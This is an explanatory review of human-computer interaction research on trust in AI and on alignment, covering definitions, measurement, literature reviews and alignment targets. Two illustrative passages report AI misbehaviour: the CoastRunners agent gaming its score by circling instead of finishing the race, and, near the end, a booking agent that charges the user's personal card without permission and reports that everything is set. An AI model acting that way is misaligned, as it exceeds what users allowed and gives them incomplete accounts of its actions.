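# Trust and alignment in human-computer interaction research on AI: concepts, methods and findings

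## What human-computer interaction research is and the terms it uses

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems that serve them well. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) repeats a standard definition from 1992, which describes HCI as designing, evaluating and implementing interactive systems for human use. When the system is an artificial intelligence (AI), HCI researchers study whether people trust it, whether they follow its output when they should, whether it does what they wanted, and how it changes their work and the lives of people around them.

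The field draws on many others. *HCI*, a chapter in the 2013 model curriculum of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), lists psychology, ergonomics, computer science, graphic and product design, anthropology and engineering. Among the field's methods, controlled experiments and questionnaires come largely from psychology, long observation of a workplace from anthropology, and building prototypes to see what people do with them from design and engineering.

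HCI researchers, like other computer scientists, publish mainly at conferences. The largest is CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, which has met yearly since 1982. CHI 2026's *Insights into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 3,182 for 2023 to 6,730 for 2026. The organisers accepted 1,702 papers in 2026, according to CHI 2026's *Papers Chairs' Welcome* (2026). Among the narrower venues, CSCW covers cooperative work, HRI covers robots, and ACM IUI (2025), the conference on intelligent user interfaces, invites work that combines AI and HCI. Much of the research on trust appears outside HCI, in psychology, medicine, management and engineering. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) had to search five databases to assemble the 1,156 articles in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*.

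### From autopilots to agents

Research on trust in machines began with automation in cockpits, ships and industrial plants. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later AI researchers often cite, opens with three cases. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In all of these settings, a trained operator watched a machine and decided when to step in, which engineers call supervisory control.

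Researchers next studied classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as scans with and without a fracture. In what researchers call AI-assisted decision-making, a person makes a decision using their own expertise and the program's recommendation. The person now weighs one recommendation after another instead of watching over a continuous process. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) suspect that experimenters nonetheless kept the old arrangement of one human supervisor and one subordinate machine, with fixed roles and a repetitive task. In a real clinic, by contrast, surgeons, patients, students and data engineers all deal with the same software for different purposes, and its role can change over time.

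Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) came next, and they produce text in reply to almost any request. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 CHI papers from 2020 to 2024 that engage with LLMs and found them spread over ten domains. Some of these papers used the LLM as a research tool or a stand-in for human users rather than studying it. Chatbots also complicate the older experiments, because a person who accepts a draft letter cannot be scored against a single correct version, as they can when judging whether a scan shows a fracture.

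The field's newest object of study is the agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for working with agents, criticizes AI developers for often treating people as only a source of labels, rankings and demonstrations. It instead treats people as collaborators and evaluators who adapt to the system as they use it.

Liao and Xiao summarise a history of HCI evaluation in five phases. Evaluators first counted how often a system failed, then measured its speed, then its users' performance, then its ease of use, and finally users' whole experience, including their feelings. Each phase followed a change in who used computers, from trained professionals at large specialised machines to nearly everyone.

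### Where "trust" and "alignment" came from

Researchers studied trust in organisations and personal relationships before engineers applied the concept to machines. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might mediate people's relationships with automation as it does their relationships with each other. Lee and See built on that suggestion and on a 1995 account of trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. They explain that the concept is useful because trust helps people cope with complexity. Nobody can check everything a colleague does, and few operators fully understand a modern control system, so people rely on trust where complete understanding is impractical.

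The term "alignment" came to HCI later, from AI research. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) traces the concern behind it to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines that pursue our purposes and whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with. The AI researcher Stuart Russell spoke of a "value alignment problem" in a 2014 interview quoted in *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023). *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, among researchers concerned with very advanced future systems. By 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was applying the word to ordinary language models whose output was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, which was much closer to what HCI researchers already studied.

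HCI researchers took up the word "alignment" within a year or so. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) recast alignment as something a user and a system work out through an interface. Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, argued that alignment, in its sensible form, is human-centred computing, an academic field that already exists, and that "perhaps we don't need the word". Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, instead wanted HCI to take a larger part, noting that the community's voice was "notably absent" from several alignment workshops at AI conferences in 2024. Their own session at CHI 2025 drew over 100 people and filled the room. Most of these authors use alignment broadly to mean the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend or value, but they disagree about which people count and whether intentions or values should be the standard.

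### Trust, reliance and a doctor with a scan

Suppose a doctor is looking at an X-ray of a wrist. Software has already marked a possible break in the scaphoid, a small bone whose fractures are hard to see. The doctor must decide whether to treat the patient for a fracture.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach a goal in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". By "agent" they mean any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf, not only the AI agents of recent years. In the doctor's case, the goal is a correct diagnosis, the uncertainty is whether the software is right, and the vulnerability is the harm a mistake would do, first to the patient but also to the doctor's standing. If the doctor saw the same image in a quiz with nothing at stake, their opinion of the software probably would not count as trust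 in this sense.

Reliance is behaviour, such as the doctor acting on the software's reading or leaving the task to it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the field's two most cited definitions, points out that Mayer and colleagues instead defined trust as an intention.

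Many things besides trust can affect whether someone relies on a system. One doctor may distrust the software but work in a hospital that requires staff to follow its reading unless they write a justification. On a busy night, this doctor follows it every time. Another doctor may trust the software completely but never open it, because the fractures that reach that clinic are obvious at a glance. Lee and See describe operators who trusted the automation and meant to use it but had no time to switch it on, or found that doing so took more effort than it saved. A researcher who measured trust by counting accepted readings would wrongly conclude that the first doctor trusts the software more than the second.

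Trustworthiness, by contrast, refers to the properties of the software, such as reliability and robustness, that would justify trusting it, whether or not anybody does. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, distinguish this actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is the user's assessment. A polished interface may raise the doctor's assessment of the software without making its readings more accurate.

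Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. If the software reads 90 of every 100 scans correctly, a doctor who expects about 90 correct readings is well calibrated. One who expects 99 overtrusts it, and one who expects 60 shows what Lee and See call distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If the software read wrist scans well and rib scans badly, but the doctor trusted it almost equally on both, the doctor's trust would have poor resolution even if it were right on average.

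Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. (The automation literature uses the related terms "misuse" and "disuse".) Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A doctor who knows that the software gets ten readings in a hundred wrong still does not know which ten, and may accept all hundred. To avoid that, the doctor needs a way to tell bad readings from good ones, whether from the image, the patient's symptoms or the software's display.

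### From an idea to a number

Trust is what social scientists call a construct, an abstract quality that cannot be observed directly. They call the concrete measure that stands for it an operationalisation. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) recommends that researchers distinguish the concept, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements, so that people can debate each one separately.

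In the doctor example, the concept is trust. One researcher's instrument might be the statement "I can depend on this software", rated from 1 to 7, and the measurement a 5. Another might count how often the doctor changes a diagnosis after seeing the software's reading, and get 12 changes in 40 scans. Both could publish the result as a study of trust. But if trust is an attitude, the second researcher has measured reliance. Scharowski and colleagues take this view and hold that a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust. The first researcher may not have measured trust either, since a doctor may tick 5 because the software looks modern, or to be polite to the person who built it.

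Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users claim it captures, or to which a finding holds outside the study. Researchers check the first part in several ways. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) starts with face validity, whether the measurements look plausible, and then turns to content validity, whether the measure covers the whole construct. Content validity is hard to establish for a contested idea, because one measure is unlikely to cover several rival understandings of it. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which lists trust among the concepts that can't be observed directly, describes two more checks. Convergent validity means that scores correlate with things theory links to the construct, and discriminant validity means that they stay distinct from things theory treats as separate. The doctor's trust score should rise with willingness to hand over a scan when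 the choice is free, but it should not simply reflect how much the doctor likes new gadgets.

The second part of validity is how well a study's findings apply outside the study. Liao and Xiao use a scheme that divides this into three parts: how close the setting is to the real one, how well the measured response represents what people really do, and how closely the materials resemble what people would meet. An experimenter who shows the doctor 20 scans on a laptop, with the software set up to misread ten of them, falls short on at least the setting and the materials. The experimenter may have good reason to do this, because in a clinic where the software rarely errs, collecting enough errors to study could take months.

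### The main kinds of study

HCI researchers have several ways to study the doctor, and each suits a different question.

- In questionnaires and opinion surveys, doctors rate statements about the software, which suits the question of what people think of it and how common each view is.
- In a controlled experiment, researchers assign doctors at random to different versions of the advice and record their decisions, which suits the question of whether a particular feature changes reliance. Many use a judge-advisor design: the doctor gives a diagnosis, sees the software's reading, and may then revise.
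- In a user study of alignment, people try to get a system to produce something they have in mind, which suits the question of whether they can convey what they want and check what they get.
- Through interviews, diaries and workplace observation, researchers learn how doctors fit the software into a working day and what reasons they give, which suits questions of how and why.
- In a randomised trial in everyday use, some doctors get the software for weeks or months and others do not, which suits the question of what difference it makes under ordinary conditions.
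- With usage records, the logs of a deployed system, analysts reconstruct what people did with it, which suits the question of how often each kind of use occurs.

HCI researchers can evaluate a design without users by having experts inspect it or a computer model simulate the user. These methods are inexpensive, but a survey of 24 years of CHI papers found that most authors studied real people. Quantitative work such as laboratory studies and surveys came first, and qualitative work began to catch up in the 1990s.

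The psychologist Joseph McGrath gave the usual explanation of why no single method is best. Researchers want findings that apply to many people, precise measurement with control over other influences, and a realistic setting, but McGrath argued that a study cannot maximise all three. Mutlu teaches this argument in *Methodological Choices*, a university course on HCI methods. A sample survey reaches the widest population but takes people's answers out of context. A laboratory experiment gives the most precision, but the control that makes it precise also makes the situation artificial. A field study is the most realistic but sacrifices precision and breadth. Because the methods have different weaknesses, researchers can use one to make up for the weaknesses of another. For example, the hospital's logs would show that the first doctor accepted every reading, and an interview could reveal that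 the reason was the rule about written justifications.

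## What researchers mean by trust in AI

Researchers on trust in AI most often cite Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. The definition doesn't specify what a person must believe about a system to trust it, or what they trust it to do. Researchers have answered these questions differently, and their answers affect what they ask in questionnaires and what they vary in experiments.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

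In their 1995 model of trust within organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness depends on believing that the other party can do what is needed (ability), wishes one well (benevolence) and consistently follows acceptable principles (integrity). A doctor would hesitate to hand over a patient for the night to a colleague who seemed skilled but indifferent to other people's patients, or kind but not skilled enough.

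Benk and colleagues found that articles on trust in AI rarely cited this model before 2012, but by 2021 it was the third most cited work in their collection. Researchers who adopt the model should measure all three beliefs, yet many measure only ability. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that 38% of the articles they reviewed treated appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual ability. They also repeat the prediction from Mayer's model that integrity will matter most early in a relationship and benevolence will matter more as it develops. Testing this would require following people over time, but 88 of the 128 highly cited articles that Benk and colleagues read closely measured trust only once.

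In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) find it "oddly anthropomorphic" to credit machines with ability, benevolence and integrity. They note that this would not be odd if trusting an AI system really meant trusting the people who developed it, though other scholars dispute that it does. Toreini and colleagues, whose model Knowles and Richards examine, similarly propose that people who cannot assess a system judge its developer's ability and benevolence instead.

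People do, however, perceive benevolence in machines. In one experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, participants rated a more human-like system as more benevolent, though they did not behave more trustingly towards it. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) lists smiling and showing interest in the user among the "benevolent features" that raised trust in virtual agents. But a designer can add or remove a smile without changing whose interests the agent serves.

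Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives are set by the organisation that deploys it. They point to announcements that advertising may enter the output of chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a firm adds advertising without changing the chatbot's manner, the chatbot will sound as warm as before, but people who ask it for shopping advice will have less reason to think it serves them, because the firm's purpose has changed. Benevolence, as a reason for trust, therefore seems to belong mainly to the firm, and to the system only in the sense that its designers built it to serve certain interests. People can perceive benevolence in either, so a researcher who asks them whether a chatbot has their interests at heart won't know which one they had in mind.

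Integrity has a similar problem. Bach and colleagues describe an AI system's integrity as repeatedly completing tasks satisfactorily, which is hard to distinguish from reliability.

### Trust as a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, focus on what a person trusts a system to do, which they call the contract. A contract can be any explicit or implicit expectation about the system's behaviour, such as that it will diagnose correctly, keep data private or not discriminate by race. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept vulnerability to its actions. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. In their view all trust in AI has this form, so a researcher has to say which contract is at issue. For example, a doctor may trust software to detect fractures in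 wrists but not in ribs, and asking whether the doctor trusts "the software" would blur the two.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to tell its likely successes from its likely failures. They imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time, no better than chance. If it assesses creditworthiness, it may still be right more often about some groups of applicants than others. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can trust the model for the groups it is usually right about, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

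They also separate warranted from unwarranted trust by cause. Trust is warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness, so that changing the trustworthiness could change the trust. If a doctor trusts a program because of its handsome screen, making its readings worse would leave the trust where it was, and the trust is unwarranted. This holds even if the program happens to be excellent, in which case the doctor is merely lucky. Jacovi and colleagues derive a test from this:

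1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for instance by damaging it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again, and take the size of the change as the level of warranted trust.

A practical weakness of this test is that people can only respond to a change they notice. A doctor whose trust rests on years of good readings may see too few cases in an hour's experiment to spot a drop from 95% to 90% accuracy. Her trust would then stay the same, as if it had been based on how the screen looks. An experimenter who finds no change in trust therefore needs to check that participants had a fair chance to notice the drop in accuracy.

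*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the contract into a score, which is a person's estimate, based on evidence about the model's behaviour, of how likely the model is to keep it. Deciding how closely humans should supervise the model also requires information about risks and consequences. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) also builds on the contractual account, but concedes that it may be over-simplified and misses much of how trust works in human societies. Another difficulty is that, while the contract for fracture software is easy to write down, someone who asks a chatbot for a letter, then a recipe, then advice about a rash has no single contract with it.

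Jacovi and colleagues' account is still partly anthropomorphic, because they define AI as automation to which the user attributes intent. They suggest that trust in other automation can count as mere reliance.

### Reasons, feelings and behaviour

Psychologists also distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on reasons such as a colleague's record of good decisions, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond, such as the feeling that the colleague cares. Knowles and Richards observe that researchers in explainable AI, who try to show people how a system reaches its output, assume that trust is largely cognitive. Researchers who share this assumption will vary a system's accuracy or explanations, while those who suspect that feelings matter more will vary its warmth, voice or face and will want to follow the same people for longer.

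The affective side of trust is more prominent with chatbots. Gulati and Oliver argue that people trust them for their fluent language, apparent empathy, quick and confident replies, and ease of use. The lack of a face may also help, because people disclose more when they don't feel watched or judged. Some of these reasons aren't affective, since someone who infers competence from good grammar has formed a belief about ability, though on poor evidence. Gulati and Oliver base their argument on earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and they call for research to measure the gap between how trustworthy chatbots seem and how they perform against ethical standards.

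Bach and colleagues report that users trusted a virtual agent more when its voice had a lower pitch, and when they were given text instead of a synthetic voice. Pitch does not affect whether the agent's advice is right, so the extra trust from a lower pitch would be unwarranted if the contract is to give good advice.

Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish perceived trust, which people report in questionnaires or interviews, from demonstrated trust, which researchers infer from behaviour. About 40% of the articles in their review measured perceived trust, 26% demonstrated trust and 20% both, while the rest had no user study. Demonstrated trust is reliance, and calling it trust can cause confusion. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants' trust ratings and their reliance diverged. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision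 Making?*, recommend the clumsier but clearer term "trust-related behavioral measure".

Actual trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. To judge whether trust is appropriate, researchers have to compare a system's actual trustworthiness with what users perceive, but there is no common scale for the two. For example, an average rating of 5 out of 7 is not obviously too high or too low for a system that is right 90% of the time. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that there is no ground truth for how trustworthy a system is at a given performance or explainability score. Experimenters can instead test whether ratings rise when the system improves, but people who rate a nearly perfect system 2 and a perfect one 3 would pass that test despite being badly calibrated.

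### What reviewers found when they counted definitions

There are many accounts of trust, so a reader needs to know which one a study uses. Several teams have reviewed whether researchers specify the account they use. The results depend heavily on how each team selected its papers.

| Review | Where they searched | What they kept | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vereschak and colleagues | ACM Digital Library, up to January 2021 | 83 full papers with experiments on trust in which a person made the final decision | 22 papers defined trust, in 11 different ways |
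| Bach and colleagues | EBSCO and Web of Science, January 2011 to May 2021, with HCI among the search terms | 23 studies of what influences user trust | 7 defined trust, 8 conceptualised it without a definition, 8 did neither |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | ACM and Scopus, 2012 to June 2022, for phrases such as "appropriate trust" and "over-trust" | 65 articles from 1,697 search results | 312 of the articles they sought in full (75.3%) defined neither appropriate trust nor a related concept |
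| Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues | Two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to September 2025, for the word "trustworthiness" | 43 papers from 235 | Seven themes in how authors understood trustworthiness; 34 papers with no explicit verification or validation |

The three older searches all ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their counts cover research on robots, automated vehicles, decision aids and earlier virtual agents, so they don't measure how often researchers who study today's chatbots define trust.

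The two reviews' figures don't form a trend, because Vereschak and colleagues looked for definitions of trust, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues looked for definitions of appropriate trust and related concepts, such as calibrated or warranted trust. The 75.3% also comes from a larger pool than the 65 articles in the final review, which included only articles with at least an implicit definition. Of those 65, 16 offered new definitions, often unconnected to earlier work.

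Bach and colleagues found that researchers invented their own definitions less often. Of the seven papers in their review that defined trust, four used Mayer's definition, two used Lee and See's, and one made its own. But seven papers is a very small group, and three of the 23 studies reviewed were themselves literature reviews. Bach and colleagues accept variety in definitions and advise researchers to pick the one that suits the context.

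Vereschak and colleagues see a bigger problem in the experiments. Only three of their 11 definitions mention vulnerability, and they found that researchers often failed to build the elements of trust into their tasks. If participants have nothing to lose, they argue, the experimenter is studying confidence rather than trust. For example, a patient who takes a harmless remedy for a mild complaint is confident in the doctor, while one who accepts a treatment with serious possible side effects trusts the doctor. Jacovi and colleagues, who describe trust in contractual terms, also require that something be at stake. They looked at seven datasets common in research on explaining language models and found that only two or three involved both real effort and real stakes.

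Researchers can create stakes in a study, though these are usually modest. Mehrotra and colleagues found some element of risk in 78.3% of the user studies they reviewed, mostly points to win or lose (45.7%) or performance bonuses (21.7%). Only one study used an inherently risky task, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. It is doubtful that losing points makes a person vulnerable in the sense that Lee and See meant.

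Missing definitions of trust matter because researchers don't all measure the same thing. The most cited article in the collection of Benk and colleagues introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. The article did not define trust. Participants either said whether they would trust a prediction or chose between models, and the chosen model counted as "trusted". But a person can pick the better of two models without being willing to depend on either. Of the 128 highly cited articles, 56 applied no theoretical model of trust in AI, and only six drew hypotheses from theories of trust. Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" has simply become a convenient word.

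The 2026 review by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues covers more recent work, but it examines accounts of trustworthiness rather than trust. They deliberately excluded papers that discussed trustworthiness without measuring or modelling it. Even in the remaining papers, they found that researchers confused measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some researchers based trustworthiness on transparency, others on reliable performance, whether or not anyone can see inside the system. Nine papers used Mayer's model, Lee and See's or a published standard. The sample is narrow, covering only two conferences, but the confusion evidently continued there after chatbots arrived.

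### Whether trust should be the goal

Knowles and Richards make a more basic complaint, which better definitions would not answer. They say researchers usually value trust because they presume that people won't adopt AI without it. Distrust then becomes an obstacle, and whether a system deserves trust matters less than whether people can be persuaded, or even tricked, into using it. But distrust can be useful to the people who feel it, because it draws attention to what is wrong with a system. The framing they criticise is easy to find. Bach and colleagues open their review by describing user trust as a key to fostering adoption, and Mehrotra and colleagues found that most industry guidelines aimed to build users' trust. Only Google's PAIR guidebook offered key considerations for calibrating it.

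Researchers usually reply that the goal should be appropriate trust. Mehrotra and colleagues define this as a match between a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness and its actual trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful when it makes people distrust a model that deserves distrust. On this view, a warning that halves the use of a bad medical chatbot has worked, even if it hurts sales. Gulati and Oliver expect appropriate trust to conflict in practice with the goal of increasing trust, since telling people about a chatbot's error rates and use of personal data may well lower their trust.

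The reply seems right about what researchers should aim for, but it is less convincing as a description of what they do. Trust was a stated motive in 24 of the 43 papers that Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues reviewed, but they found too little work on what level of trust would be appropriate. They also point out that when customers trust a product too much, correcting them means publishing unfavourable information, which costs the seller money. For trust to be appropriate, someone other than the seller therefore has to establish how good the system is and tell people. If nobody does, a study that reports higher trust as an improvement is open to the objection that Knowles and Richards raise.

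Chiou and Lee, whose work Mehrotra and colleagues discuss, argue for making automation responsive enough to support people in an ongoing process of trusting, rather than trying to maximise or calibrate trust.

### People who never chose the system

Appropriate trust is still a goal for users, who can examine a system and decide how far to depend on it. Knowles and Richards argue that most of the public cannot do this. Someone whose bank turns down their loan may not know that the bank used AI. They lack the expertise and time to assess and monitor the bank's software, let alone every other system that affects them. They may not understand the risks, and they often cannot opt out. Mayer's model assumes that a person forms beliefs, decides to accept a risk and then acts, and each of these steps fails in this case.

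Knowles and Richards draw on sociological work about how people trust institutions. Patients trust a doctor in a white coat without investigating the doctor's training, because they assume that a wider system sets rules for doctors and punishes those who break them. Public trust in AI would work similarly, resting on what Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution". They use this term for the rules that AI companies must follow and the resources for enforcing them, rather than for the companies themselves. People need to see enforcement happen, because rules that nobody enforces lose their legitimacy. Knowles and Richards therefore want documentation that outside auditors can check, and they argue that the public has good reason to withhold trust until regulation provides real accountability.

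This argument is theoretical, and they did not test it. It predicts that visible enforcement should raise public trust more than explanations of how a model works, which differs from the prediction behind much explainable AI. It also suggests that survey respondents who say they distrust AI may be judging regulators rather than any product they have used.

The studies that reviewers have collected are poorly suited to checking this. Participants used the system directly in 75 of the 80 experiments that Vereschak and colleagues examined. Benk and colleagues excluded studies that measured trust in something other than the AI itself, such as the organisation providing it.

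## What researchers mean by alignment and social impact

A person can have good reason to trust a system's competence and still find that it has done something they would not have wanted. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a digital assistant that answers email for someone who supervises students. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The supervisor has turned down such requests before for the sake of consistency, so the assistant sends a polite refusal that cites the supervisor's rules. But the assistant has only the facts and the precedents, not the values behind them, and this time the supervisor would have said yes because the emergency was serious enough for care to outweigh the rule.

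Alignment failed here even though the letter was competent. Researchers have written more about what a system should be aligned with than about whose wishes count.

### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could aim to match, and HCI researchers often start from this list. To see how the six differ, suppose a traveller in New York tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference in Washington.

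| Target | The agent does... | What it might do for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | Books the cheapest fare, on a flight that lands after the conference has begun |
| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | Books the cheapest flight that arrives in time |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour suggests I prefer | Books an evening flight, because the traveller has usually chosen those |
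| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | Avoids the evening flight, because airlines often cancel it and the traveller does not know this |
| Interests | what is objectively best for me | Picks a flight that leaves time for a night's sleep, whatever the traveller usually does |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Suggests the train, because the traveller thinks unnecessary flights are wrong |

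Gabriel finds problems with each target. Instructions fail when a system takes them too literally. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a fast-moving agent will face choices that its user has formed no intention about.

Revealed preferences are practical to use because records of behaviour are easy to get. But many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A traveller who always flies in the evening may like to sleep late, or may have children to take to school. Behaviour also says little about what people want in emergencies, which are rare. And people sometimes want things that harm them, or want to control how others live. Gabriel also repeats the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities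 may learn to want less than they deserve. The email assistant similarly misread behaviour when it inferred a fixed preference from the supervisor's earlier refusals.

Informed preferences would correct for ignorance, but someone has to decide what the person would want if they knew more, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody. A person's interests are also a poor guide on their own, because stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel therefore favours principles grounded in values, which could let people direct their own agents within limits that protect others. Someone must still decide which values to use, and it is unclear who that should be. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than searching for the one true moral theory.

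The choice of target affects what a researcher has to measure. A researcher may be able to test whether an agent follows instructions by comparing the request with the result, but to test whether it follows intentions, someone has to ask the user what they meant. Testing whether it serves people's interests may require tracking their health or finances for months. Values are the hardest to define, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition as too vague to put into practice. It proposes that values are the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people what guided a choice they made.

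Hegemann and colleagues treat values, goals and preferences as three levels. Values are abstract and hold across situations, goals are what someone pursues in a particular task, and preferences rank the available options. An observer cannot always infer someone's values from their goals and preferences. A traveller whose goal is to go by train may care about the climate or may be afraid of flying, and an agent that guesses the wrong reason will give bad advice about the next trip.

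### Values that alignment researchers leave undefined

In practice, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers rely heavily on preferences, for instance by giving people what their clicks suggest they want. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to find out how common this reliance is among researchers. They started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems, mostly language models, with human feedback. They then found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and kept 94 that seriously addressed value alignment. Two annotators read each of the 94 papers and answered a set of questions about it.

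Of the 94 papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. In 91%, the researchers named no particular group whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who rated the model's output, and that number was usually below 100.

In a typical training procedure, preferences come to replace values. A model produces two answers to a prompt, a rater picks the better one, and researchers adjust the model to produce more of what raters pick. If one rater prefers an answer because it is kinder and another because it is shorter, the data record the same choice for both and omit their reasons. In some of the papers, a second language model did the rating, so no person's reasons were involved. OpenAI's researchers were unusually frank in one of the four starting papers, where they wrote that their procedure aligned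 GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in any broader sense.

The 82% describes research on learning from human preferences or feedback, not all alignment research, because all four starting papers are on that topic and the papers that cite them were always likely to give preferences a central place. Hegemann and colleagues make a similar point and mention exceptions, such as a test called ETHICS that states its moral criteria. The annotators also disagreed quite often. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper dealt in preferences or principles, so that result is fairly reliable. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so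 the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static deserves little weight.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and also found that researchers often use "value alignment" imprecisely. They suggest defining it as an ongoing process in which people and autonomous agents express abstract values and apply them in different settings, while coping with their own limits and with groups that want different things.

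Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argued on a statistics blog in 2024 that HCI researchers can help with alignment, though perhaps not in the way machine-learning researchers expect. She thinks machine-learning researchers can probably design a good rating task on their own, but HCI researchers bring a habit of finding out what different groups want before settling on an objective. Hullman compares this to hiring a statistician to analyse a dataset and being told you should have collected different data. She sees little incentive for most machine-learning researchers to accept such slow and disruptive help, and suggests that HCI researchers who want influence should learn machine learning.

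### Agreeing on the task, the method and the result

All six targets are easier to apply if the user knows what they want before the system starts. Often, users find out only when they see what the system produces. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Interactive AI Alignment*, therefore look at alignment during use. They note that people using older software choose operations one at a time, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, while people using current AI describe an outcome and the system decides how to reach it.

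The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gaps that users of older software face. They must work out how to turn a goal into commands (the gulf of execution) and then what the system has done (the gulf of evaluation). Terry and colleagues adapt this idea to AI and distinguish three kinds of alignment. Specification alignment is agreement between user and system on what the user wants. Process alignment is agreement on how the system will produce it. Evaluation alignment is the user's ability to check and understand the result.

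*SPEAR* illustrates all three with one task. A user at Columbia University in New York asks an agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. Both words are vague, so the agent proposes specific criteria: a flight from LaGuardia to the airport closest to Washington, for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user replies that JFK, which is farther away, is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent revises its criteria and asks for confirmation. The user and agent now have specification alignment, though the agent may still fail to find such a flight.

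Next the agent tries to pay, but the company's payment account has expired. The booking page has the user's personal card on file, so the agent charges that and reports that everything is set. The agent has booked the right flight, but process alignment has failed because it treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays.

Finally, the agent reports that the flight is confirmed. The user then knows that a booking exists, but not whether it is the right one. A more useful message would support evaluation alignment by showing the price, $350, and noting that the flight arrives at 12:30, half an hour after the user's deadline. It would also include a button to look for an earlier flight.

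Terry and colleagues divide evaluation further into verification and comprehension. The traveller can verify the price and arrival time against their limits in a few seconds. Comprehending the booking, including what they would owe if they cancelled, takes longer. Comprehension becomes more important as systems take on work their users could not do themselves.

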